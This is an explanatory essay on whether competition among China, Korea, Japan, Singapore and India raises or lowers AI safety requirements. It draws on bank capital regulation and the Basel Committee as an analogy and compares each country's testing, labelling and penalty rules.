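# Does competition between Asia-Pacific countries raise or lower AI safety requirements?

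## What regulatory competition is and why bank rules are used to study it

Regulatory competition occurs when governments set rules partly to attract or keep business that could go elsewhere. Researchers have long studied it in taxation, pollution control, company law and banking, and more recently in artificial intelligence. China, Korea, Japan, Singapore and India all want AI investment, skilled engineers and AI companies, and they regulate those companies differently. A common fear is that each government will require less safety than it otherwise would, to avoid losing business to less strict countries. Others expect competition to raise safety requirements, and some expect it to make little difference.

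The question is hard because the rivalry between countries and the differences between their rules are both consistent with competition raising requirements, lowering them or having no effect. Korea may compete hard with Japan for data centres and still write its AI law for reasons unrelated to Japan. To know whether competition changed a rule, we would need to know what the rule would have been without the competitor, which nobody can observe.

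### Arbitrage, races and convergence

People often confuse regulatory arbitrage, regulatory races and regulatory convergence. Regulatory arbitrage occurs when firms shift activity to a country with lighter rules, whether or not any government reacts. A race occurs when governments change their requirements in response to each other, downward in a race to the bottom and upward in a race to the top. Convergence means only that the gap between countries' rules shrinks over time, whatever the cause or direction.

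Suppose country A requires AI developers to pay for 100 hours of outside testing before they release a model, and country B requires 40. If a developer moves its laboratory from A to B to save money and neither government changes its rule, that is arbitrage alone. If no developer moves, but ministers in A cut their requirement to 80 hours for fear of losing one and ministers in B respond by cutting theirs to 20, that is a race to the bottom without arbitrage. It is also not convergence, because the gap is still 60 hours. If instead A keeps its rule and an accident in B leads B's parliament to require 90 hours, the rules converge to within 10 hours of each other, even though no firm moved and B was not responding to A.

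| What happens | Rule in A (hours) | Rule in B (hours) | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 40 | 70 | 30 |
| A developer moves from A to B | 100 | 40 | 70 | 30 |
| A cuts its rule and B answers | 80 | 20 | 50 | 30 |
| B reacts to an accident at home | 100 | 90 | 95 | 5 |

The last two columns follow *Causes and conditions of cross-national policy convergence* (Holzinger and Knill, 2005), which measures convergence as a fall in the standard deviation (how widely countries spread around their average). It measures direction separately, by whether the average rises or falls. Arbitrage changes neither column. The figures for the race would be the same if A and B had each cut their rules for domestic reasons, unaware of the other. Holzinger and Knill compare such cases to people who open their umbrellas at the same moment in a rainstorm without copying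 one another.

Distinguishing these events matters because people routinely use evidence of one to argue for another. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), OpenAI has warned that "regulatory arbitrage" will drive AI development to countries with minimal oversight. Taken literally, this is a forecast about where firms will go. It supports lighter rules at home only if one also assumes that governments should match each other's leniency, which is how a race starts.

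Academic work also draws conclusions about governments from the behavior of banks, though more cautiously. Houston, Lin and Ma (2012), in *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows*, found strong evidence that banks had transferred funds to markets with fewer regulations, and took this to suggest that there may be a race to the bottom. But the transfers alone cannot establish that governments responded by loosening their rules.

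Arbitrage can also do harm when countries are not competing to lower their standards. In a 2016 post on the Oxford Faculty of Law blog, Boyer and Kempf argue that weakened standards are a smaller problem in banking than regulators' inability to control risk-taking by banks that can invest anywhere. On that view, a country's rules could lose much of their effect even if it kept all of them.

Radaelli's *The Puzzle of Regulatory Competition* sets out the standard logic of a race to lower standards. One country lowers its standards to attract capital and skilled workers, and the others lose business and lower theirs. Every government ends up worse off than if they had all coordinated, but any that holds out alone loses business. Radaelli adds that firms can shop for lighter rules only if they can compare them. A company learns little from comparing two tax rates if the countries also differ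 in what they tax, how they keep accounts and how strictly they collect. Countries whose rules are already somewhat alike may therefore compete harder than countries whose rules are wholly different. AI developers in Asia plausibly face the same difficulty, since a binding statute in one country is hard to compare with voluntary guidance in another.

### What counts as an AI safety requirement

Here, an AI safety requirement means a duty on those who develop or deploy AI to test, disclose, label, report incidents or limit risk. For example, the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, carry out adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and report serious incidents (Mehta, 2026, *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*).

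Governments also regulate AI for purposes other than safety, most obviously to control content, and sometimes do both in the same document. Counting those other rules as safety requirements would distort the comparison. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold model AI regulation as a game between governments and companies, in which firms can comply, evade or leave. Their example of leaving is Google and Meta, which pulled out of China rather than comply with its censorship laws. Treating censorship as safety regulation would wrongly score China as strict on safety and those departures as firms fleeing safety rules. Content rules are also hard to rank from lower to higher standards. Holzinger and Knill use media regulation as their example of this problem, because restricting harmful content competes with freedom of information. Some rules serve both purposes, and a duty to label AI-generated video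 counts as a safety requirement even where officials also value it as a tool of control.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes Brussels, Beijing and Delhi as rivals whose legal models are "competing products", with the Delhi model appealing to developing countries because it costs little to adopt. This may well be real regulatory competition, but it concerns data and privacy rules, including India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act. A government could win it without changing how much testing AI models undergo.

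Industrial promotion, meaning subsidies, tax breaks and cheap computing power, also makes the effect of safety rules hard to isolate. A subsidy can draw a developer to another country even when safety requirements stay the same, so a move that follows a subsidy is not evidence about safety rules. *AI regulation* (2025), a journal article by Lancieri and colleagues, describes governments using AI rules, privacy law and intellectual property law together to promote national interests. A single score for how strict a country is on AI is therefore close to useless here.

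The word "bottom" implies that rules are getting worse as well as lighter. The legal scholar Swire, writing about American environmental law, distinguished a race to laxity, in which rules get lighter, from a race to undesirability, in which the public ends up worse off. Lighter rules can be an improvement if the old ones achieved nothing. Radaelli would drop "top" and "bottom" altogether, but the words are still workable for AI testing and reporting duties if they refer only to how much a government requires, not to whether the requirement is good.

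### How bank capital works

Researchers have been able to look for all three events at once in bank regulation. A bank takes deposits and lends most of the money out. If enough loans go unpaid, the bank cannot repay its depositors. Customers then lose access to credit, other banks come under strain, and governments step in with deposit insurance and emergency loans. Because the public backs banks in this way, regulators require that the owners lose money first.

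The owners' stake is the bank's capital. A bank with $100 of loans and $8 of capital can lose $8 on those loans before the losses reach depositors. A capital ratio expresses this as a percentage: the bank's own funds divided by its assets, with each asset weighted for risk. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Capital Requirements* (2026), a primer for the US Congress, works through an example with a 6% requirement and $100 of assets that carry a 20% risk weight, such as claims on another American bank:

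6% × 20% × $100 = $1.20

So the bank needs $1.20 of capital against those assets. Most lending to companies carries a weight of 100%, so $100 of those loans would need $6.

Risk weights matter to anyone looking for a race to the bottom, because a regulator can relax a rule by lowering either the required ratio or the risk weight. A lower risk weight is harder to spot. Cutting it from 20% to 10% would halve the capital in the example to $0.60 while the published requirement stayed at 6%. In 2026 American regulators lowered a simplified ratio for small banks from 9% to 8%. They have also proposed changes to how banks calculate risk-weighted assets, which a researcher who tracked only headline ratios would miss.

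### The Basel Committee

A bank's failure can also harm banks in other countries. In 1974 Bankhaus Herstatt, a medium-sized West German bank very active in foreign exchange, collapsed. The New York interbank market, where banks deal with one another, came to a standstill, and according to Citéco's *Collapse of the Herstatt Bank in Germany*, several other institutions nearly failed too. Finance had become international during the 1960s while regulation stayed national, as the Council on Foreign Relations puts it. At the end of 1974 the central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a club of rich countries, responded by founding what is now the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision. The committee traces its origin to the Herstatt failure.

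The Basel Committee issued its first capital standard in 1988. The current version, in *Minimum risk-based capital requirements*, sets total capital at no less than 8% of risk-weighted assets. That total must include better-quality capital equal to at least 6% of risk-weighted assets and common equity equal to at least 4.5%. Common equity is mostly shareholders' money and retained profits, and it absorbs losses first. The standard adds a buffer of 2.5% to these minimums.

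Under its *Charter*, the Basel Committee has no supranational authority and its decisions have no legal force. Members decide by consensus and commit to writing the standards into national rules on an agreed timetable. The standards are minimums, so any member may require more of its banks, as regulators in Singapore and India have done. The Committee has 45 member institutions from 28 jurisdictions, which oversee more than 90% of the world's banking assets (Das and Byres, 2024, *Basel Committee at 50*). All five Asian countries compared here are members.

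Since 2012, members of the Basel Committee have also checked each other through the Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP), which examines whether each member has adopted the standards on time and whether its domestic rules match the agreed minimum. It also checks whether individual banks calculate their ratios in comparable ways. For roughly its first four decades, the Committee had no such peer review and left implementation to each country. Das and Byres report that some governments resisted the assessments, either on grounds of national interest or because they found the exercise too mechanical. They nevertheless consider the programme a success, though Byres is a former secretary general of the Committee, so he is not a neutral judge.

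### Why the comparison is useful, and where it strains

Banks resemble AI developers in the respects that matter for a race. They can move business between countries, the officials who regulate them answer to national governments, and a failure under one country's rules can hurt people in another. Unlike AI, banking also has decades of figures on capital ratios and cross-border lending for many countries. Mehta calls the problem of governing advanced AI structurally analogous to that of banking before the 2008 crisis. In both, finding a risk does not ensure that anyone acts on it, and checking firms one at a time misses dangers that build up across a sector. However, Mehta uses the analogy to design new AI rules modeled on Basel, and it is not evidence on whether countries race.

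The comparison between bank rules and AI rules is weaker in two ways. No AI rule has a number like the capital ratio, so measuring the gap between two countries' rules takes some judgement. Also, a government that regulates its banks loosely may have to pay when they fail, so it has a reason to be strict even when countries compete. It is much less clear who would pay for an AI accident, so competition could weaken AI rules more easily than bank rules. Evidence that bank regulators did not lower their standards is therefore only somewhat reassuring about AI.

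### What would show a race

We could identify a race between countries by looking at whether their requirements rose or fell, whether the gap between those requirements widened or narrowed, and whether one country changed its requirements because another did.

Theory is a poor guide to whether regulatory competition raises or lowers standards, so the answer has to come from evidence of past cases. Holzinger and Sommerer (2011) tested whether environmental rules in 24 countries showed a race to the bottom between 1970 and 2005, and found a clear race to the top.

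The gap between countries' requirements shows whether they are catching up with a rival or only moving in the same direction. Theories of regulatory competition generally predict that the gap will shrink as governments adjust to each other. A steady gap does not rule out a race, as the cuts from 100 to 80 and from 40 to 20 hours illustrate, but it does mean that no country has caught up with the most lenient one. The size of the gap also depends on whether one compares principles, requirements or implementation. A January 2026 report on AI in finance by the IRSG, a British financial industry group, found that jurisdictions largely agree on high-level principles for AI but diverge significantly in how they put them into practice. Countries that sign up to the same principles have converged very little if only some of them require a test. Even countries with the same requirements may differ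 in practice because, in Holzinger and Knill's judgement, a government's adoption of a programme is a poor predictor of its implementation.

Influence is by far the hardest to establish. Holzinger and Knill list four other ways that countries' rules can become similar: a stronger power imposes them, countries agree on them by treaty or through an international body, governments learn from or imitate each other, or they solve the same problem separately. The Basel Committee's shared minimum for bank rules adds to the difficulty. When it forces the most lenient countries to raise their requirements and lets the strict ones keep theirs, the average rises and the gap narrows, which looks the same on a chart as a race to the top.

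In *Regulatory Races*, Carruthers and Lamoreaux (2016) survey research on labour, the environment, corporate governance and finance. They count regulatory competition as influential only if firms actually migrate in response to differences in regulation and governments shape their rules to affect that migration. They found that both conditions hold only rarely, and that where rules do converge, the cause is more often deliberate harmonisation or imitation. Holzinger and Knill think the threat of departure can be enough to move a government. If they are right, a race could take place without any firm leaving, and it would not show up in migration figures. Better evidence would then come from what officials say and do, such as a ministry citing a neighbour's lighter rule when it drops a testing duty, or a regulator amending a draft soon after a competitor does, with no accident, election or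 international deadline at home to explain the timing.

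## What China, Korea, Japan, Singapore and India require of AI developers

Of the five countries, China has by far the most binding AI rules. Korea has one general AI law with small fines. India has binding rules on AI-generated media but few others specific to AI. Japan has an AI law without penalties, and Singapore publishes detailed voluntary frameworks.

The form of a country's AI rules is a poor guide to how much they require of developers. Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, separates countries with a horizontal AI law, which applies the same duties across many uses, from countries that regulate by sector or application. Korea is the only one of the five in the horizontal group, but China, which Park groups with Japan, Singapore and India, requires considerably more than Korea does.

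### China

China has no general AI law. The State Council planned to submit a draft in 2024, according to *Asia*, a late-2024 survey by the law firm Ashurst, but Park thinks China is unlikely to adopt one. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, works with other ministries to issue separate rules for each kind of service. A regulation on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, requires providers whose algorithms can sway public opinion to file them with the regulator and carry out a safety assessment (解, 任 and 周, 2026, *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*). A regulation on "deep synthesis", meaning AI-generated or altered text, voices, images and video, took effect on 10 January 2023 and added a duty to label such content.

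China's main rules for developers of chatbots and image generators are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023. They apply to anyone who offers such a service to the public in mainland China, including from abroad, but not to a company that builds a model only for research or internal use. Providers must train on lawfully obtained data, remove illegal content and report it to the authorities. If the service could influence public opinion, a category that includes most public chatbots, the provider must also complete a security assessment and file its algorithm.

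*Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Service*, which a national standards committee issued in February 2024, sets out how to do the assessment and lists 31 risks. Assessors ask the model at least 1,000 questions from a test bank, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. The 5% limit prevents a model that refuses everything from passing.

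This is real testing before release, but much of it measures how well developers control content. The first group of risks on the list covers political offences, such as undermining state power or national unity. The others include discrimination, breaches of privacy and infringement of intellectual property. None of the 31 concerns whether a model could escape human control or help someone build a weapon. IAPP's *China's new AI rules* also describes the earlier Chinese regulations as focused on content safety, algorithm governance and data protection. China's lead over the other four countries is smaller if only the parts of the assessment that protect users and the public from harm count as safety testing.

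China's labelling duty became much more specific on 1 September 2025, when the Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect. Providers must put a visible or audible label on content that could mislead people, and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Platforms that distribute the content must check for the hidden label and flag material they suspect is synthetic.

China's legislature also added AI to the Cybersecurity Law, in an amendment in force since 1 January 2026. The new article commits the state to supporting AI research, training data and computing infrastructure, improving ethics rules, and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. This is the law's first reference to AI, but it sets goals for the government and places no direct duty on developers. The amendment's practical effect on companies comes from a separate change, which raised the maximum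 fine for the most serious cybersecurity breaches to RMB 10 million, about $1.4 million.

The rules that followed in spring 2026 deal with more specific dangers. Ten government bodies issued measures on AI ethics review, dated 20 March and published on 2 April. The law firm Han Kun (汉坤, 2026) says the measures turn abstract ethical principles into procedures that firms can carry out and officials can check.

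On 10 April the CAC and four other agencies adopted rules for AI companions, which took effect on 15 July 2026. They cover services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to offer the public continuing emotional interaction, according to the translation in シティユーワ法律事務所's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). Before launch, a provider must assess the service's safety and send a report to the provincial cyberspace administration. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that the provider must do so again on reaching 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The second assessment matters because an app that looks harmless with a few thousand users may change a good deal by the time it has a million.

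Han Kun adds that the CAC has published draft rules on "digital humans", AI-generated characters that present themselves as people. The 2026 rules that IAPP describes also cover AI agents, which act on a user's behalf by operating other software. IAPP says the new rules came about because the older ones gave only limited guidance on agents, ethics and humanlike AI.

No Chinese rule sets special duties for the most capable models. The closest document is the voluntary AI Safety Governance Framework, which the national standards committee published in 2024 and revised in 2025. It discusses misuse and loss of control. Penalties for breaking the binding rules come mostly from other statutes, including the Cybersecurity Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, which allows fines of up to 5% of annual turnover. According to Ashurst, the most severe penalty is criminal prosecution.

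### Korea

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act (also translated as the AI Framework Act) on 26 December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. The president signed the Enforcement Decree, which contains most of the specific figures, the day before the Act took effect (Digital Policy Alert, *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act*, 2026).

An amendment to South Korea's Basic AI Act took effect on 21 July 2026. Some reports mistake this for the start of the Act itself. The Assembly passed the amendment on 31 December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*. MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026) reports that the amendment's decree covers public procurement, help for groups with poor access to AI, venture funding for startups, and research institutes. In the Korea Legislation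 Research Institute's official English list of the amended Act's articles (2026), all the new articles are in the chapter on developing technology and industry. The amendment therefore changed very little in what a developer must test, label or report.

The Act's duties depend on the kind of AI. Providers of generative AI must tell users in advance that the product runs on AI and must mark its output as AI-generated. The law firm Shin & Kim's guide, *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), explains that a machine-readable watermark is enough for ordinary output, but realistic fakes need a label that users can clearly recognise. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, written for American exporters, adds that recent guidance allows more flexible notices when content stays inside a service, such as a chatbot or a game, than when users can download and share it.

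High-impact AI means systems that could significantly affect life, safety or basic rights and that operate in a listed area. The list in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), an English translation, includes energy, drinking water, medical devices, nuclear facilities, police use of biometric data, hiring, lending, transport and the grading of school pupils. Providers must:

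- check whether their system falls into the category
- run a risk management plan
- explain the system's results as far as is technically feasible
- protect users
- assign human oversight
- keep records of all this

They need only "endeavor" to assess the effect on people's fundamental rights. The Act bans no uses of AI, although civil society groups had pressed for bans like those in the EU's AI Act.

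The Act's duties on very large models come closest to what people usually mean by AI safety. Under Article 32, a developer must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a process to monitor and respond to safety accidents, and send the results to the science ministry. The Enforcement Decree limits these duties to systems that are trained with at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), use state-of-the-art technology, and are likely to have a broad and significant effect on life, safety or basic rights. This computing threshold is ten times the level at which the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

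According to Park, no Korean model reached the threshold in early 2026. Park cites estimates of 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4 and 3.8 × 10²⁶ for GPT-4.5, both American models. So the strictest Korean duty applied only to foreign companies, at least at first. A foreign company without a Korean office must also appoint a local representative if it has, for example, total annual revenue of KRW 1 trillion or at least a million daily Korean users.

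The maximum fine is KRW 30 million, about $20,000. According to Shin & Kim, only a few breaches lead directly to a fine, chiefly failing to give advance notice and failing to appoint a representative. A provider that labels its output wrongly or fails to meet the high-impact duties first receives a corrective order, and faces a fine if it ignores the order. For a foreign company with revenue of KRW 1 trillion, the maximum fine is 0.003% of annual revenue. The ministry's power to order a company to suspend a service is a much more serious threat, though the ministry is holding back from most investigations and fines for at least the first year.

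Korea's requirements also shrank between the Act's passage and its entry into force. The text of the duties hardly changed, but the ministry defined them to cover fewer systems. Its guideline on high-impact AI left out most systems in which a person makes the final decision, and the decree exempted medical products, nuclear facilities, self-driving cars and self-navigating ships from some or all of the duties if they comply with their sector's laws. According to the ministry, few existing uses other than highly automated cars now qualify as high-impact.

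The ministry also decided that companies that merely use AI in their business are "users", whom the law protects, rather than operators, whom it regulates. Park gives the example of a firm that buys software to screen job applicants. The EU's law would require that firm to protect the applicants. Under the Korean guidelines, the software's developer must protect the firm, and the applicants get almost no protection.

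Korean lawmakers have proposed both tightening and loosening the Act's requirements. 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, counted nine amendment bills proposed between 22 June and 3 August 2026, all pending at the time. One would let the state designate and manage models that threaten national security. Another would make companies define an AI agent's permissions in advance. A third would drop the labelling duty for minor edits such as colour correction or a generated background.

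An amendment that did pass, in October, requires publicly funded projects to share their training data through the government's AI Hub (이, 2026, *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과…데이터 연계·개방 의무화*), but it has little to do with safety. On 6 November the presidential AI strategy council approved a framework for all future AI bills. *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (김, 2026) describes the framework as clarifying existing standards for companies instead of adding duties. The council made an exception for misuse that endangers life or basic rights and that existing law cannot handle. The framework suggests a pause in new general duties, though individual lawmakers can still propose them.

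### Japan

Japan's AI Promotion Act became law in May 2025 and took full effect that September. Park describes it as relying on government guidance, cooperation and international norms instead of regulation and penalties.

The Act created a headquarters for AI strategy under the prime minister and required it to draw up a national plan. It asks companies to make an effort to use AI appropriately and to cooperate with government measures. Officials may investigate cases in which AI has infringed people's rights, then give guidance and advice. They cannot use the Act to fine anyone or order a product off the market. A company that did not follow the advice would still risk bad publicity and trouble under other laws, such as those Ashurst lists on personal data, copyright and unfair competition.

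Japan's Cabinet adopted the first AI Basic Plan in December 2025. It sets out policies to spread the use of AI, strengthen the country's ability to develop it and make it more trustworthy. The plan directs the government's own work and does not require developers to do testing or labelling.

Japan's AI Guidelines for Business, published in April 2024, are voluntary. They set out ten principles, including safety, transparency and respect for human dignity, with further guidance for advanced systems. Japan also used its G7 presidency in 2023 to launch the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Under the code, developers should test their models before and after release, share information about incidents, and use watermarks or similar techniques where feasible. Its contents are closer to a frontier safety regime than anything binding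 in the other four countries, but the code is also voluntary.

### Singapore

Singapore has issued more guidance on AI than most countries, but almost none of it is binding. Its 2023 national AI strategy, which Park quotes, calls for interventions that are "risk-based, tiered, and adapted for specific vertical sectors". In *AI Governance in the Indo-Pacific*, Nachiappan (2026) describes Singapore's approach in June 2026 as trusted regulation, international partnerships and industry-led standards.

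Singapore published its first Model AI Governance Framework in 2019 and a second edition in 2020. The framework advises companies on internal responsibilities, how far people should be involved in automated decisions, managing AI systems and communicating with the people affected. A separate 2024 framework for generative AI recommends watermarks, records of where content came from, better data management and a process for reporting incidents. The law firm Ashurst notes that because compliance is voluntary, companies can struggle to know how enforceable the guidance is.

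In January 2026 Singapore's government added a framework for AI agents. It recommends limiting in advance which tools and data an agent can reach, keeping named people accountable for what it does, testing and monitoring it, and telling users what they are responsible for. It also recommends that companies judge the risk before deciding how much freedom to give an agent, since one that can move money out of a company's account may do more harm than one that can book travel. China's 2026 rules also cover agents, but Singapore's guidance is optional.

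Singapore is distinctive in giving companies tools to test their own AI systems. AI Verify, a free software toolkit launched in 2022, uses standard tests to check a system against 11 internationally recognised principles. The government later backed Project Moonshot, a toolkit for testing large language models. Companies can show customers the results, but testing is voluntary and the results do not decide whether a company may release its product. China, by contrast, requires providers to complete an assessment before offering a covered service.

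Singapore puts more pressure on financial firms than on other companies. The Monetary Authority of Singapore, which is both central bank and financial regulator, issued principles of fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency for AI in 2018. In November 2025 it proposed guidelines on AI risk that would cover all financial institutions. Boards would oversee AI risks, and each firm would list the AI systems it uses, judge how much each one matters, and test and monitor them accordingly. The authority's guidelines are not law, but it considers them when assessing how well a firm manages its risks, so a bank that ignored them could face closer supervision.

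A 2024 Singaporean law bans realistic AI-made or manipulated content that shows election candidates saying or doing things they did not. The ban applies from the calling of an election until voting ends. The law does not create a general duty to label synthetic media.

### India

In November 2025 the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology published the India AI Governance Guidelines. In a passage Park quotes, the ministry says a separate AI law is not needed, given its current assessment of the risks. It prefers that existing regulators apply laws on information technology, data protection, consumer protection and crime to AI. The guidelines recommend voluntary commitments, support from a national AI safety institute and a national database of AI incidents. They do not require developers to test models before release.

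India had briefly gone further. On 1 March 2024 the ministry told platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering untested or unreliable AI models to people in India, though the advisory's legal force was uncertain. Two weeks later the ministry replaced it with a version that dropped the permission requirement but still asked them to tell users that such models might be unreliable.

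The binding rules came through internet law. In February 2026 the ministry amended its rules for online intermediaries, the companies that host or carry other people's content, to cover "synthetically generated information". Services that let users create such content must label it prominently and embed lasting metadata or an identifier so that others can trace its origin. The largest social media platforms must ask users to declare whether their posts are synthetic, use technical measures to check the declarations, and label synthetic posts. The amendment also cut the deadline for removing unlawful content after an official order from 36 hours to three. Routine edits, such as colour adjustment, do not count as synthetic unless they change the content's meaning. Korean lawmakers were considering much the same exemption in July.

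An intermediary that does not comply with the rules can lose its legal protection from liability for what users post, but there is no separate fine for a missing label. For a large platform, losing that protection may be worse than a fine, because there is no limit on the number of possible lawsuits and prosecutions. The threat matters very little to a company that only trains models and hosts no content.

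### The rules side by side

The table compares the rules on the points where the five countries differ most. "Guidance" means that companies may choose whether to follow it.

| | China | Korea | Japan | Singapore | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Main form** | Binding | Binding | Law without penalties, plus guidance | Voluntary frameworks | Voluntary guidelines, binding media rules |
| **Testing before release** | Required for public services that can influence opinion, and for AI companions | No general test; risk assessment for very large models | Guidance | Guidance and free test tools | Not required |
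| **Most capable models** | Guidance | Risk management and reports to the ministry at 10²⁶ operations, with two further criteria | Voluntary code of conduct | Guidance | No specific duty |
| **Labelling** | Required: visible and hidden labels | Required: visible for realistic fakes, visible or hidden for the rest | Guidance | Guidance | Required: visible labels and metadata |
| **Incident reporting** | General cybersecurity rules | Monitoring system for very large models | Voluntary code of conduct | Guidance | General cybersecurity rules; voluntary AI database proposed |
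| **Maximum penalty** | RMB 10 million under the Cybersecurity Law; up to 5% of turnover for data breaches; prosecution | KRW 30 million; suspension orders | None under the AI Act | None under the frameworks | Loss of protection from liability |

All five countries make at least some companies report cyberattacks. India's national cyber response agency has required companies since 2022 to report attacks within six hours, including attacks on AI systems. China has set deadlines for reporting serious cybersecurity incidents since November 2025. Those rules would cover the theft of a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), but probably not a model that gave thousands of people dangerous medical advice while working exactly as built. None of the five appears to require developers in general to report accidents of that kind. Korea's law comes nearest. Its Article 32 requires a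 system for responding to accidents and a submission of results, but sets no deadline for reporting individual accidents.

### Whether requirements rose or fell

At the end of January 2023, China was the only one of the five with binding rules written for AI. None of the five requires less of developers now than it did then. China has added duties almost every year, extending its rules from recommendation algorithms to generative AI, content labels, ethics review and AI companions. Korea had no AI law and now has a general one. India has added rules on synthetic media. Singapore and Japan have published much more guidance, but Japan's AI law added only weak duties and Singapore's general frameworks added no binding ones.

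Whether requirements have risen or fallen depends a great deal on the starting date. Korean requirements on paper fell between December 2024, when the Assembly passed the Korean Act, and the date the Act came into force, as the ministry narrowed who had to comply and which systems counted. In India, requirements rose for two weeks in March 2024 and then fell back. China loosened its generative AI measures before they took effect. The draft of April 2023 required training data and output to be true and accurate and included fines of up to RMB 100,000. The final version called for providers to take effective measures to improve accuracy, and removed that fine.

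Comparing only the laws in force in 2023 and 2026 would miss all three of these retreats, as well as any strict rule that a government considered but never published. So the record is consistent with competition having kept requirements weaker than they would otherwise have become, but not with a race to the bottom in the binding rules that governments already enforce.

The Korean ministry narrowed the Act by reducing the number of systems that count as high-impact AI, while leaving the duties on those systems unchanged. Bank regulators can loosen capital requirements in a similar way, by cutting risk weights without changing the capital ratio. A comparison of the five countries based only on their statutes would miss the Korean change.

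### Whether the gap narrowed

AI rules have no number like the capital ratio to compare across countries. A crude way to measure the gap is to score each country 1 for a duty if it has a binding rule on it written for AI, and 0 if it doesn't. The average score is the share of countries with such a rule. The standard deviation, which Holzinger and Knill use to measure the gap, is zero when all five countries or none have the rule, and largest when they split three to two.

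| Duty | Binding in January 2023 | Binding in December 2026 | Gap in 2023 | Gap in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling | China | China, Korea, India | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| Testing before release | China | China | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Most capable models | None | Korea | 0 | 0.40 |
| Reporting AI accidents | None | None | 0 | 0 |

On this count, the gap widened for the duties on labelling and on the most capable models, and stayed the same for the other two.

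The labelling result is odd, since more countries now require labels than before, and it comes from the scoring. When one country out of five has a rule, the other four agree with each other, and as more countries adopt it, the group moves towards an even split before it can reach agreement. If voluntary guidance scored 1 and a binding rule scored 2, labelling rules would have converged instead. In January 2023 China would score 2 and the others 0, a gap of 0.80. In December 2026 China, Korea and India would score 2, and Japan and Singapore, which recommend watermarks without requiring them, would score 1, a gap of 0.49.

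The second scoring is probably fairer for labelling. A developer that sells the same image generator in all five countries can satisfy all of them with one system of visible labels and metadata, and the guidance in Japan and Singapore is consistent with the law in the other three. The three binding rules have also become more similar in their details. China and India both require a visible label and a hidden mark, and both place duties on the platforms where people share content. Korea accepts a hidden mark alone for ordinary output, and its law does not cover the ordinary users who, as Park points out, make most deepfakes. Korea is now the most lenient of the three, but it is much closer to the other two than it was in 2023, when it required nothing.

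The same scoring would also show a smaller gap for testing, because Singapore, Japan and to some extent Korea now recommend or partly require it, but that result would be misleading. A label is much the same whether a company adds it by choice or by law, whereas a developer running a voluntary test can choose which risks to test for, decide what counts as passing, and release the model whatever the result. In China, providers write their own test questions, but the standard sets the risks they must cover, the sample sizes and the pass rates, and they must complete the assessment before launch. China has also extended this duty to new kinds of service while the others have no general testing requirement, so the gap in testing between China and the rest has grown.

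Of the five countries, only Korea has binding duties for the most capable models, and they apply to models whose training passes 10²⁶ operations. Unless the ministry raises that threshold, the duties will cover more models as developers build larger ones, and the gap between Korea and the other four will widen even if no law changes. A fixed computing threshold can also miss a model that reaches the same ability with less training, so the rule could become a less reliable way to identify the most capable models.

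## The case that competition lowers requirements

China, Korea and India each weakened an AI rule soon after announcing it. People who fear a race to the bottom attribute such retreats to competition. Safety requirements add expense and delay for developers, who can choose where to train, test and launch their models, so every government has a reason to require slightly less than its neighbours, whatever it thinks of the risks.

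Compliance costs matter most to small companies. An industry official quoted in The Asia Business Daily's *Does This Qualify as High-Impact AI?* describes Korean startups without in-house lawyers going from law firm to law firm for advice on the AI Basic Act. Unlike a startup, a large developer can spread the cost of that advice over millions of users. Something similar happened in banking. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri puts the cost of the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking reform that followed the 2008 crisis, at more than $50 billion a year, and adds that 90% of small banks reported higher compliance costs.

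Time may matter more than money. According to Abiri, Chinese regulators held back ERNIE Bot, a chatbot made by the search company Baidu, for roughly six months while they completed its security assessment. Firms argue that AI capabilities double about every six months, so a product delayed that long may be out of date when it launches. Part of the delay was probably because ERNIE Bot went first. By early September 2023, less than a month after China's generative AI rules took effect, eleven companies had completed their filings, and most leading Chinese models later cleared the process within weeks.

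OpenAI told the British government in 2025 that companies decide where to train models based on "regulatory clarity, infrastructure cost, and ease of compliance". Training is easier to move than launching, because a developer can train a model in any country with enough chips and electricity and then sell it almost anywhere. But a Korean company that launches in Japan to avoid Korea's labelling duty also gives up its Korean users until it complies. So the argument that competition lowers requirements is stronger for duties on training and testing than for duties on services that local people use, which make up most of the binding rules in China, Korea and India.

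### A two-country example

Suppose countries A and B each choose strict or light safety rules and share 10 units of AI business, 5 each when their rules match. If one country has lighter rules, it draws 3 units from the other. Light rules also cause accidents and misuse that do 2 units of harm to the country that chose them.

If both countries have strict rules, each gets 5. If A switches to light rules, it gets 5 + 3 − 2 = 6, and B is left with 5 − 3 = 2. B then does better by switching too, because it wins back its 3 units of business and suffers only 2 units of harm. Both now have 5 − 2 = 3, and neither will return to strict rules alone, since it would then get only 2. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, because light rules are each country's better choice whatever the other does, yet both would prefer the 5 they started with.

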